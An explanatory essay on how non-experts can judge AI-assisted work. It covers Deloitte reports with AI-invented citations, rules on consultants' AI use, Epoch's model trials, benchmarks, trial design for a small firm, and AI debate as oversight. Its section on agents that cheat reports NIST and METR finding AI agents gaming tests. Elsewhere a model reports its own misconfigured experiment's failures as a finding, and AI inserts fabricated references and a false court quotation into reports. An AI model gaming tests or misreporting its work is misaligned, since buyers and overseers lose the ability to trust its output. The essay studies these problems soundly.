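Governments that pay consultants for advice see only the finished document and may not know which parts came from an AI system, whereas hospitals that switched on a sepsis alarm knew it was software. In 2025 Deloitte, the largest of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, gave the Australian government a report containing invented references and an invented court quotation. Governments have since drawn up rules on consultants' use of AI, and the case is a useful test of what such rules can do.

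### What the department ordered

Australia uses a system called the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise welfare claimants who miss requirements such as applying for jobs. In 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused some penalties because of doubts that they were lawful. That December it hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check whether the system's computer code matched the law and the department's policies.

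The department knew about some of the AI work. Deloitte had proposed using AI to analyse the code, and the department assessed the proposal and agreed to a tool built on ChatGPT, which ran in the department's own cloud account. The department did not know that Deloitte's team also used AI shortly before delivering the report. Deloitte described this second use in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released. The team had given AI tools a list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the required style. The team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case.

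These clerical jobs are riskier than they sound, because completing a citation can mean supplying details that the draft lacks, and a language model can easily make them up.

On 1 July 2025, three days before the date on the final report, staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", according to emails the department released. Three links in the footnotes led to a "page not found" error, and several others had a stray space in the address. These looked like typing mistakes, and most of them probably were. Checking links could not expose an invented book, because a reference to a book usually has no link.

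### How the errors came out

On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked the department about several works cited in the report that did not seem to exist. Fortune (2025) reported that the welfare academic Chris Rudge had spotted them. The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford confirmed that she had written neither of the two books the report attributed to her. The report also got the title wrong for an article by Terry Carney about the conditions governments attach to welfare, and cited it to support a point about modular software.

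A few days later, the journalist wrote again about a court case that the report had misquoted. The case was Amato v Commonwealth, a leading case on "robodebt", an earlier scheme that used automation to claim debts from welfare recipients. The report quoted "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order in the case. The judge's name is Davies, the order has no paragraph 25 or 26, and the quoted words do not appear in it. The department wanted to know whether its automated penalties were lawful, and it received a false account of a key judgment on automated welfare decisions.

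In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte said it had told the department about the cause of the errors. The department replied that Deloitte had apologised but had never mentioned generative AI. It also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee (letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations).

Deloitte supplied a corrected report on 26 September. The report newly disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft-hosted version of OpenAI's models, and news coverage emphasised this. Deloitte's covering letter describes the disclosure as a record of the AI work on the code, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had approved. The letter lists no new disclosure about the citations, where AI had caused the errors. Deloitte's chief risk officer had overseen a full review of the corrected report, but a third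 version replaced it in February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Deloitte has given two accounts of its checking. In the September letter, it said staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with its policies and caught some errors but not all. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). Anyone writing rules for consultants would want to know which account is right, because requiring the same checks in a contract would achieve little if staff did them and still missed dozens of errors, while a penalty for skipping the checks might help if staff skipped them.

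By December the partner responsible was leaving, and the Department of Finance had asked every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year whether it had concerns about the firm's work (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025)). The department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers and investigating whether the firm had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing, states that three reports to the Senate had recorded no breaches of the code. Those reports cover only consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million, so they would have excluded this contract whatever the investigation found.

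### A health plan with the same fault

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page health staffing plan, for which it had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. In November a local news site found at least four references to research that did not exist or that nobody could find (The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*). Deloitte later admitted that AI had caused these errors.

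Some of these references supported advice on how to spend money. The plan cited one to show that retention bonuses cost less than recruiting new staff. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data to do it. The plan cited another non-existent paper for the claim that hiring locally is usually the cheapest option. Both claims may well be true, but the plan didn't give the province the evidence it had paid for.

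Deloitte and the province's health department both stood by the plan. The department said the plan's long-term value lay in its model for forecasting how many staff each occupation would need, and that the false references did not affect the model (Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). This is a fair defence of the forecasts, but not of the advice on bonuses and local hiring.

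Other consulting firms have faced similar accusations about research they published themselves. Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*, reported that an investigation in June 2026 found a KPMG paper on the benefits of AI to be full of material invented by AI. In November, Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, described up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies in an Accenture paper.

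### Relying on the firm's name

The Australian report was a credence good for the department. The department hired Deloitte to write it, and Deloitte's staff delegated part of the work to AI. The department wanted an independent opinion, so it would have needed an outsider even if its own programmers could have reviewed the code.

A buyer in this position relies heavily on reputation. Deloitte belonged to a panel of approved firms, and the government had assessed each firm's capability, experience, fees and risks before admitting it, according to the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026). But that assessment could not cover a report that had not yet been written.

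Relying on a well-known firm is often sensible, because the firm stands to lose future work if it does a bad job. That incentive is much weaker when nobody finds out the job was bad. Both governments published their reports, so people who knew the subject could read the footnotes at no cost to the buyer. A company that commissions a confidential market study doesn't get this help from outside readers.

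In Canada, Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, complained to the provincial accounting regulator. The regulator decided that it had no power to investigate, because the province had hired Deloitte Inc., the consulting company, while the regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm. Ryan Stack, an accounting professor at Acadia University, told Brake that the consulting arm benefits from the audit arm's reputation without facing the same regulation. A buyer might reasonably have assumed that the standards behind Deloitte's audits also applied to its advice.

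AI also makes footnotes less useful as a sign of effort. Finding sources for a report with more than 130 footnotes used to take many days. AI can now add them in minutes, so a buyer impressed by a long list of references may be rewarding very little work.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Some errors in these reports take much more work to find than others. The table gives rough estimates of that work, and its last row is hypothetical because nobody has shown that Deloitte's analysis of the code was wrong.

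| Error | What would reveal it | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| A book that its supposed author never wrote | A library search, or an email to the author | Minutes |
| A quotation from paragraph 25 of a court order | Opening the order, which has no paragraph 25 | Minutes |
| An article on welfare conditions cited for a point about software | Reading the article | An hour |
| Employees counted twice in a staffing review | Comparing the count with payroll records | Days |
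| A wrong conclusion about whether code follows the law | A programmer and a lawyer tracing the rule together | Weeks |

A buyer with no knowledge of welfare law could have done the first two checks. If one in ten of about 140 references was false, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 3% chance of missing all the false ones. Checking the sample at five minutes per reference would have taken two and a half hours. The department could have done this before paying the final instalment, when Deloitte still had nearly A$98,000 to gain from fixing the report.

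The fourth row covers Wellington City Council in New Zealand, which paid Deloitte NZ$435,000 to review its staffing. In November 2025 Deloitte reported that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. But Deloitte had counted some employees twice, treated part-time staff as if they earned full-time salaries, and assumed that any role with "project" in its title duplicated another. The report also overstated staffing costs by NZ$21.5 million, according to council papers.

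The papers gave 284 as a more accurate number of surplus staff, before allowing for other possible errors (IT Brief New Zealand's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026)). The mayor said that AI had written "large chunks" of the report but did not say which, and Deloitte stands by its conclusions. People have long made mistakes like these without AI, so the case is weak evidence about AI. But it shows that such errors are much harder to find than a fake book, because readers needed the council's staffing records to find them. Some became public only about nine months after the report.

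### Whether the findings stand

Deloitte maintains that its corrections did not affect the Australian report's findings or recommendations. A department spokesman said the substance of the review had not changed, according to *Deloitte AI report* (2025). The article quotes a critic who argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis.

Deloitte's position is plausible. Many of the report's footnotes cite interviews and internal documents, and a false reference to a law book doesn't change what the code does. But outsiders found errors only in the part of the report they could check. They had no access to the code or the interview records, so the lack of reported errors in the technical analysis is no evidence that it was sound. A team that didn't check its footnotes properly may also have been careless elsewhere, although different people may have handled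 the footnotes and the analysis.

The best available comparison is a separate investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government. It found that payment cancellations under the framework were unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. In July 2025, a month before the errors became public, officials noted that the Ombudsman's draft and Deloitte's review had common themes, including poor alignment with the law and weak assurance (a briefing released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations). This overlap supports Deloitte's broad conclusions, but it can't confirm each finding about the code, and both reviews drew on information from the same department.

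As a more specific test, the department could also choose some of Deloitte's findings at random and have a programmer and a lawyer trace the same rules without seeing Deloitte's answers. The department owns the code, so it wouldn't need Deloitte's permission.

It could also ask for the list of sources that Deloitte's team gave to the AI. If the AI only garbled real references, each false one should match a real work on that list. If some don't, the team may have written claims without any source. According to a line-by-line check of the references, Deloitte replaced one of the invented Crawford books with a real work that Crawford wrote with two other scholars. That work might have been the original source, or somebody might have looked for it afterwards to support a sentence already in the report. The list could help show which.

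### Australia's rules for consultants

In March 2025 Australia published model contract clauses for sellers who use AI in their services (AGS's *Legal update no. 327*). The clauses require a seller to get the agency's written approval before using an AI system, according to Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*. They came out three months after the department hired Deloitte, and agencies don't have to use them (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025).

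The government later strengthened the standard forms for hiring consultants from its panels. An agency must now choose whether to allow AI. If it does, the consultant must describe which systems it will use and how, use only approved systems, check their output and keep detailed records (an email released by the Department of Finance). The government also planned a clause making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, according to the Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

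The approval rule would have required Deloitte to tell the department about the AI work on citations. The department would probably have approved it, since it had already approved AI for the much harder job of analysing code. Staff could have used the disclosure to decide what to check, but they would still have had to do the checking. Disclosure will become less informative as more consultants use AI, because a declaration that nearly every bidder makes can't help a buyer choose between them.

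The duty to check output mostly repeats what Deloitte already required of its own staff. It gives an agency a clearer claim for a refund, but the agency still has to discover that the checks failed. The duty to keep records is more useful, because an outside expert could use the prompts and source lists to reconstruct what happened. Of these rules, it comes closest to letting an agency judge the work, although the agency still has to find the expert.

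An agency could instead ban AI altogether. The Department of Finance's guide warns that this could make projects slower and more expensive, and it might also be the error of disuse. In Deloitte's case, a ban would have stopped the approved analysis of the code, which may have been valuable, but it would have been much harder to enforce against somebody using AI to tidy footnotes just before the deadline.

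Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates ten days after the story broke and added new forms in January 2026. Suppliers must declare all intended or potential uses of AI, and the province may assess the risks before or after it awards a contract (The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*). The minister responsible said the province may also audit a supplier's use of AI, but this will help only if it employs or hires people who can do the audits.

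### American and European rules

The main US rules on federal purchases of AI are in memorandum M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They apply to purchases that agencies have put out to bid since about the start of October 2025. The memorandum tells agencies to involve staff from several specialities and to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance. It also encourages them to test products before buying.

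Testing is the part of M-25-22 most likely to help a buyer who can't judge AI output, because it produces evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor. But the memo mainly covers AI that an agency sets out to buy. When an agency buys advice and the consultant chooses to use AI, as in Deloitte's case, the memo's only guidance is that the agency consider requiring disclosure.

The EU's AI Act focuses more on the people who supervise a system. Organisations that use a "high-risk" system, such as one that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's maker must design it so that those people can understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as welfare and recruitment.

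A legal duty to appoint competent overseers may persuade an organisation to pay for them, but it doesn't make people competent. The duty on makers could do more, because when a system shows why it reached an answer, a competent overseer can check those reasons. Teaching overseers about automation bias may also help a little. Skitka's short lesson helped people deal with false prompts but not with missing alerts.

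The Act's high-risk duties would probably not have covered either system in the Australian case. Formatting citations is not a high-risk use. The welfare framework affects people far more, but it seems largely to carry out rules written by people, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that does only that.

### Purchases that the rules miss

Purchasing rules help only when a purchase goes through them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities about how their governments acquire AI. They found that cities often acquire it without a conventional purchasing process. A department can buy a tool priced below the threshold for formal review, or accept a free one. Employees also said they had difficulty getting information from vendors and judging what vendors told them.

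Interviews in seven cities are a good way to discover such routes, but they can't show how common the routes are across the country. The finding is still a problem for any rule that depends on price, because price is a poor guide to the harm a tool can do, and a free chatbot can invent a reference in a health plan as easily as an expensive one.

Newfoundland and Labrador had a similar case shortly before the Deloitte story, when its ten-year education plan was found to contain false references. The two academics who led the work said the errors had probably entered the document inside the government, after they submitted their draft. Requiring suppliers to declare their use of AI would not have prevented errors introduced that way.

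## Testing AI on an organisation's own work

Buyers can learn through purchasing rules that a consultant used AI, but to find out whether the AI did the job well, somebody has to test it on that work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

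### Epoch's tasks and its standard for staff

Epoch had run an earlier round in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Graders marked the output against a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from a person doing the same job. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over.

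Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this a failed task in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected such work from an employee or sent it back. By November, one successor, Fable 5.2, averaged 82%, while the other, GPT-6.2 Astra, still averaged 65%.

A buyer who looked only at benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems, would have missed this difference. The two November models roughly tie on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Part of that gap could be luck, because there were only 11 tasks, and scoring 10% instead of 90% on one of them lowers a model's average by about 7 points.

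The finding that no model passed any task also understates what AI can do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a trial drops tasks once AI can do them, AI will always look incapable of the work that remains. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, though not of an employee. An organisation that would otherwise have hired a contractor for that job might reasonably have used one of them.

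An average score also hides how many tasks a system can take over. Suppose one system meets 80% of the rubric on each of ten tasks, while another meets all of it on five tasks and 60% on the other five. Both average 80%, but if taking over a task requires meeting the whole rubric, the second system can take over five tasks and the first none. A manager should therefore check how many tasks a system passed, and which ones, before looking at its average.

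### Why the graders had to know the work

In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who has run a few such experiments would suspect the limit straight away, but someone who has never run one could easily find the result interesting and pass it on.

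Judging the design tasks also required expertise. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model produced a graph so crammed with information that it communicated little. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same request. A manager without a design background might well have preferred the crowded one because it looks as if more work went into it.

In November the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so Epoch could not have saved money by letting them do the grading. Human graders are biased too, and may mark an AI harshly if it could replace them or their colleagues. Epoch's decision to hand over the chart task is some evidence against this, but an organisation whose staff fear for their jobs should probably use outside graders.

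### What published scores can tell a buyer

Few organisations have the resources to test every product as Epoch did, so most will start with other people's results. Several benchmarks now use tasks taken from professional work, but scores differ greatly between them.

| Test | Work it covers | Leading model when published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's trial | Epoch's research, design and data work | Fable 5.2 | 82% |
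| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, corporate law, management consulting | Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |
| GDPx | Eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, such as architecture and video | Fable 5 | 15.8% |

A vendor selling a legal assistant can accurately quote the 75.5% from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, and a sceptic can accurately quote the 15.8% from the Remote Labor Index. The Index sets a demanding standard, counting a project as a success only if human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Its projects also include a lot of design and video work that has little to do with contracts.

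GDPval, from OpenAI, is another test of this kind. A task can include up to 38 reference files, and expert graders consider structure and style as well as correctness. Few organisations could afford to pay experts to write and grade such tasks, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and an automated grader, which it does not consider a full substitute for experts.

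In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI can do a whole job. For example, somebody in a building-supplies firm has to learn that a supplier has started delivering late before anyone can ask for a clause about late delivery.

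Rankings can also reverse from one test to the next. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, the opposite of Epoch's order. The difference is equivalent to about six of the benchmark's 206 tasks, so it could easily be chance. The models also lost some marks because safety filters stop them from doing certain work in fields such as biology, which wouldn't matter to a firm that doesn't do that kind of work.

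Published scores are therefore useful for making a shortlist. The contract manager can skip a model that does badly on every test that includes legal work. But no score in the table estimates how often a system would leave a necessary protection out of this firm's contracts.

### Agents that cheat

A score doesn't show how an AI agent got its result, and some agents cheat. NIST, the US government's standards institute, searched records of AI tests and found agents that had solved tasks using information they would not have had in real use. People confirmed each case NIST reported, but the search may have missed others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. An AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

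Cheating by AI agents matters most to buyers who can't judge the work, because an agent that cheats may hand over something that looks finished but isn't. Cheating can also inflate a published test score. An agent that looked up the answers to a test won't find the answers to a buyer's own work, so it may do worse on that work than its score suggests.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so METR's finding is weak evidence of how often current models cheat. A buyer can still ask whoever published a score whether anyone checked the test records for cheating.

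### Feeling faster

Many organisations skip formal tests and ask their staff whether the tool helps, but the answers can be misleading. In a 2025 study, METR recruited 16 experienced software developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

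To know how much time AI saved on a task, a developer would have to know how long it would have taken without AI, but nobody experiences the same task both ways. Developers probably noticed the typing they were spared more than the time they spent waiting for output and fixing it.

The trial is now out of date as a measure of the tools. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR used newer data to estimate that tasks took developers who returned from the first trial 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. The real gain was probably larger, because some developers kept tasks out of the newer trial that they were no longer willing to do without AI.

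AI has improved a great deal since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. It also reports that in March 2025 a model could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. That length is now up to 27 hours, measured on a newer and harder set of tasks.

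A manager who still cites the 2025 slowdown as a reason to keep AI away from programmers is making the error of disuse. The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is less dated, because even with better software, nobody can see how long a task would have taken without it. Staff who say today that AI saves them time are more likely to be right than the developers were in 2025, but their impressions are still weak evidence of how much time it saves.

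### A trial for a firm without a lawyer

The manager of the building-supplies firm can't judge a contract, but can organise a fair test and pay someone else to judge the results. Suppose the firm signs 40 supply contracts a year and pays its solicitor £2,000 for each.

The firm should begin with contracts from several years ago, because it knows which of them led to disputes. The manager, not the vendor, picks the cases at random from the kind of contract the AI would write. A few contracts that went wrong are worth adding, to see whether the AI avoids mistakes that have already cost the firm money, but the firm should leave these out of the failure rate. A contract that never caused a dispute may still be bad, because the deliveries may have gone well, so the firm also needs a lawyer's opinion of the AI's drafts.

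For each case, the AI should get everything the solicitor had at the time, in full. Summaries would make the test too easy, and a result on two pages doesn't show how the AI will handle 200. Liu and Liu found with company filings that a model can act on a fact in a short excerpt and ignore the same fact in the full document.

The test is valid only if the AI cannot find the contract that the solicitor eventually wrote. NIST has found agents that cheat, and an agent with access to the firm's shared drive could do so by copying the signed version.

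The manager then mixes the AI's drafts with the solicitor's old ones, puts them all in the same format and removes anything that gives away who wrote them. A 6% failure rate for the AI is hard to interpret without the solicitor's drafts for comparison. If the grader also fails 5% of the solicitor's drafts, the AI looks much better than it would from the 6% alone.

The firm's usual solicitor would lose work if the AI passed, and the vendor would lose a sale if it failed, so neither should grade the drafts. A second solicitor on a fixed fee has less reason to favour either result. The usual solicitor can still help by planting errors in some extra drafts. If the grader finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is about 60%, and the firm can allow for the failures the grader probably missed in the real drafts.

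Before anyone sees a draft, the manager should write down what counts as a failure and how many failures the firm will accept. Otherwise, a manager who has spent months on the project will be tempted to explain away failures. The firm can work out a threshold from its own costs. If using the AI instead of the solicitor saves £1,800 per contract, and a serious omission costs the firm £36,000 on average, the firm breaks even when the AI fails 1,800 / 36,000 = 5 percentage points more often than the solicitor.

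The threshold should be stricter if the firm can't undo the result. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one outside the organisation. Similarly, the firm can tolerate more failures from an AI that only drafts contracts than from one that also sends them to suppliers.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the grader examines 100 of the AI's drafts and finds no failures. If the AI's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. An AI with a 3% failure rate would therefore get a perfect result in about 5% of such trials. If the manager accepts that risk of being fooled, the highest failure rate the trial can't rule out is about 3 divided by the number of clean drafts.

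| Clean cases, with no failures | Failure rate the AI could still have |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Testing on the thirty contracts suggested earlier for this firm would therefore expose a very bad system, but could not show that a system meets the 5% threshold. To show that, the firm would need about 60 cases without a failure, if it cautiously assumes that the solicitor never fails. To show a failure rate below 1%, it would need about 300.

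These numbers are right only if the grader finds every failure. If reviewers catch only 40% of failures, an observed failure rate of 2% means a true rate of about 5% (0.02 / 0.40). The firm would then need about 750 clean cases, not 300, to show that the true rate is below 1%. A detection rate of 40% isn't unusually low, since managers in the experiment on "AI employees" missed more than half of the planted errors in documents from their own fields.

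False alarms, by contrast, raise the measured failure rate. A grader who wrongly fails one sound draft in 50 would report a 2% failure rate for a perfect system. Because so few drafts are marked as failures, the firm can have another lawyer check each one at little cost.

Requiring a perfect result can also lead a firm to reject a good system by chance. An AI that fails 1% of the time easily meets the 5% threshold, but it has only a 55% chance of getting through 60 cases without a failure. If the firm instead tests 33 more cases, 93 in total, and allows one failure, the good system's chance of passing rises to 76%, while a system that fails 5% of the time still has only a 5% chance.

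Comparing the AI with the solicitor takes even more cases when both are fairly good. The firm would need roughly 430 drafts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%, but only about 20 from each if the rates were 5% and 40%. A small trial can show that an AI is much worse than a person, but it will seldom show which of two competent drafters is better.

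### Paying for it

If the second solicitor charges £250 to review a draft, 60 cases cost £15,000 and 300 cost £75,000. The larger trial isn't worthwhile for the firm, because it would cost more than the £72,000 a year the AI would save on 40 contracts. For a bank that signs 10,000 similar contracts a year, 300 reviews would be a trivial expense.

The firm can start by testing ten cases, for £2,500. An AI that fails 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting through all ten, so this step screens out very unreliable products. Several firms in the same trade could also share a bigger trial. The results might not apply equally to every firm, since a sepsis alarm's accuracy varied a lot between hospitals, but supply contracts probably differ less between builders' merchants than patients do between hospitals.

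A cheaper arrangement is to let the AI draft real contracts and have a solicitor review each one before anybody signs it. This costs £450 per contract instead of £2,000, so the firm gets most of the saving immediately, and each review adds a case to its evidence. The reviews may be worth keeping permanently. A £250 review pays for itself if it prevents a £36,000 loss more than once in 144 contracts. To show that the AI fails less often than that, the firm would need about 430 cases without a failure, which would take nearly 11 years. It is more useful for this firm to test whether the AI drafts well enough to be worth a solicitor's review, which takes only a few dozen cases.

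### Work with no known right answer

A trial is harder to design when experts don't know the right answer. If a manager wants AI to recommend which suppliers to keep, two experienced buyers may disagree about the same supplier, and the firm won't find out how a supplier it dropped would have performed.

Epoch used a rubric to grade open-ended work. The firm could write a similar one by asking experienced buyers what any sensible recommendation must take into account, such as late deliveries or a supplier's debts. This can catch careless recommendations, but a recommendation could take all of these factors into account and still be wrong.

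The firm can also change one fact and see whether the answer changes. Liu and Liu argue for validating AI analysts in this way. The manager could take a supplier's file, add a letter stating that the supplier has lost its insurance, and run the request again. If the recommendation stays the same, that suggests the AI has ignored the letter, even if it can quote the letter when asked. This test needs little expertise, because an experienced buyer only has to say which facts should change the recommendation and in which direction. The manager should run each version several times, since an AI's answers can vary even when the file is the same.

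A firm can test the AI on questions whose answers will be known later. For example, it can ask which of its current suppliers will deliver late over the next six months, seal the predictions, and then compare their accuracy with that of its own buyers' predictions. However, the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

### When the result expires

Fable's average on Epoch's work rose from 65% to 82% between consecutive rounds less than a month apart. Even if some of that came from luck or from changes to the trial, a manager who had rejected Fable 5.1 in October would have had good reason to reconsider Fable in November. GPT-6 Astra and its successor had the same average, so a new version won't necessarily do better on a particular organisation's work.

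Confident summaries of Remote Labor Index results can quickly go out of date. In mid-2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* told human resources managers that agents still completed fewer than 5% of the index's projects, and that the figure had barely moved since the index launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 15.8% for Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent at launch. The newer tests also used better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, so the improvement didn't come from the model alone. A firm that buys the same model without such software may get worse results.

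If the vendor changes the model, the firm's clean cases are now weak evidence about the system it is using. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice of any change. The firm can keep its old cases and run them again for almost nothing, but it has to pay for grading the new drafts. It might start with the cases that the previous model failed and a dozen new ones, and go back to full review by the solicitor until it has the results.

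A rejected system needs a retest date as well, and firms seem more likely to forget to set one because staff don't complain about a system they aren't using. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends repeating this kind of exercise regularly. For the building-supplies firm, every six months of unnecessary delay costs £36,000 in lost savings, while testing 30 cases costs £7,500. A retest is worth paying for if it has more than about a one in five chance of leading the firm to adopt a good system six months sooner.

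Frequent retesting gives bad systems more chances to pass by luck. If a system that makes too many errors has a 5% chance of passing each trial, a firm that runs ten trials of such systems has about a 40% chance of approving at least one. The firm can guard against this by repeating any successful trial on cases that no earlier model has been given.

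## Critiques and debates that help non-experts judge

Every trial the building-supplies firm could run needs a lawyer to mark the drafts, at £250 per draft. The manager might instead ask a second AI system to look for faults. But that system can also be wrong, and a manager who can't judge a contract can't easily judge an objection to it either. AI researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on work beyond the supervisor's own ability "scalable oversight".

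### Choosing between two experts

Long before AI existed, philosophers asked how non-experts can judge experts. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts disagree and has no time to become an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and the experts' track records.

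Laypeople can rarely check the premises of an expert's argument. But they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman counts as a sign that the first has greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that someone is a practised debater. A language model answers quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so a manager should give no weight to its speed or fluency.

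Bias is often easier for a layperson to spot. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A tool that a vendor supplies for checking its own AI deserves similar suspicion.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence, but they seem to raise the original problem again, since a layperson can't tell which of an expert's past answers were right. He answers that a claim laypeople can't judge at one time can be obvious to them later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. A firm can likewise seal an AI's predictions about late deliveries and check them once the deliveries are due. This method won't reveal that a clause is missing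 from a contract if the omission never leads to a dispute.

### A debate about a story the judge can't read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether arguments between AI systems could help a non-expert judge. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and defended different answers to a judge who could not read it.

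The debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the two copies wrote their arguments at the same time, using up to 150 words each, and could see only the earlier rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. The judge then chose an answer and gave a confidence level.

People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. They were right 78% of the time with a single AI adviser, which had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and 88% of the time with a debate. Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the story to be right at least 89% of the time.

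Khan and colleagues also found that making a single adviser more persuasive made AI judges less accurate, while making both debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This result is the best reason to take debate seriously. If it holds generally, relying on one adviser will become riskier as AI gets better at arguing, while debate will become more useful.

Khan and colleagues trained 30 human judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with each other and gave the best explanations, so the judges were not typical laypeople. The verified quotations also helped a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

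### Debates without a hidden text

Two later studies used factual claims instead of stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people about COVID-19; half of the participants held mainstream views and half held sceptical ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Again, the single adviser was right only half the time.

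| Experiment | Accuracy with a debate | Accuracy with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% (60% for people with no help) | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Rose from 63% to 70% | Fell from 61% to 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Rose from 41% to 58% | Fell from 51% to 49% |

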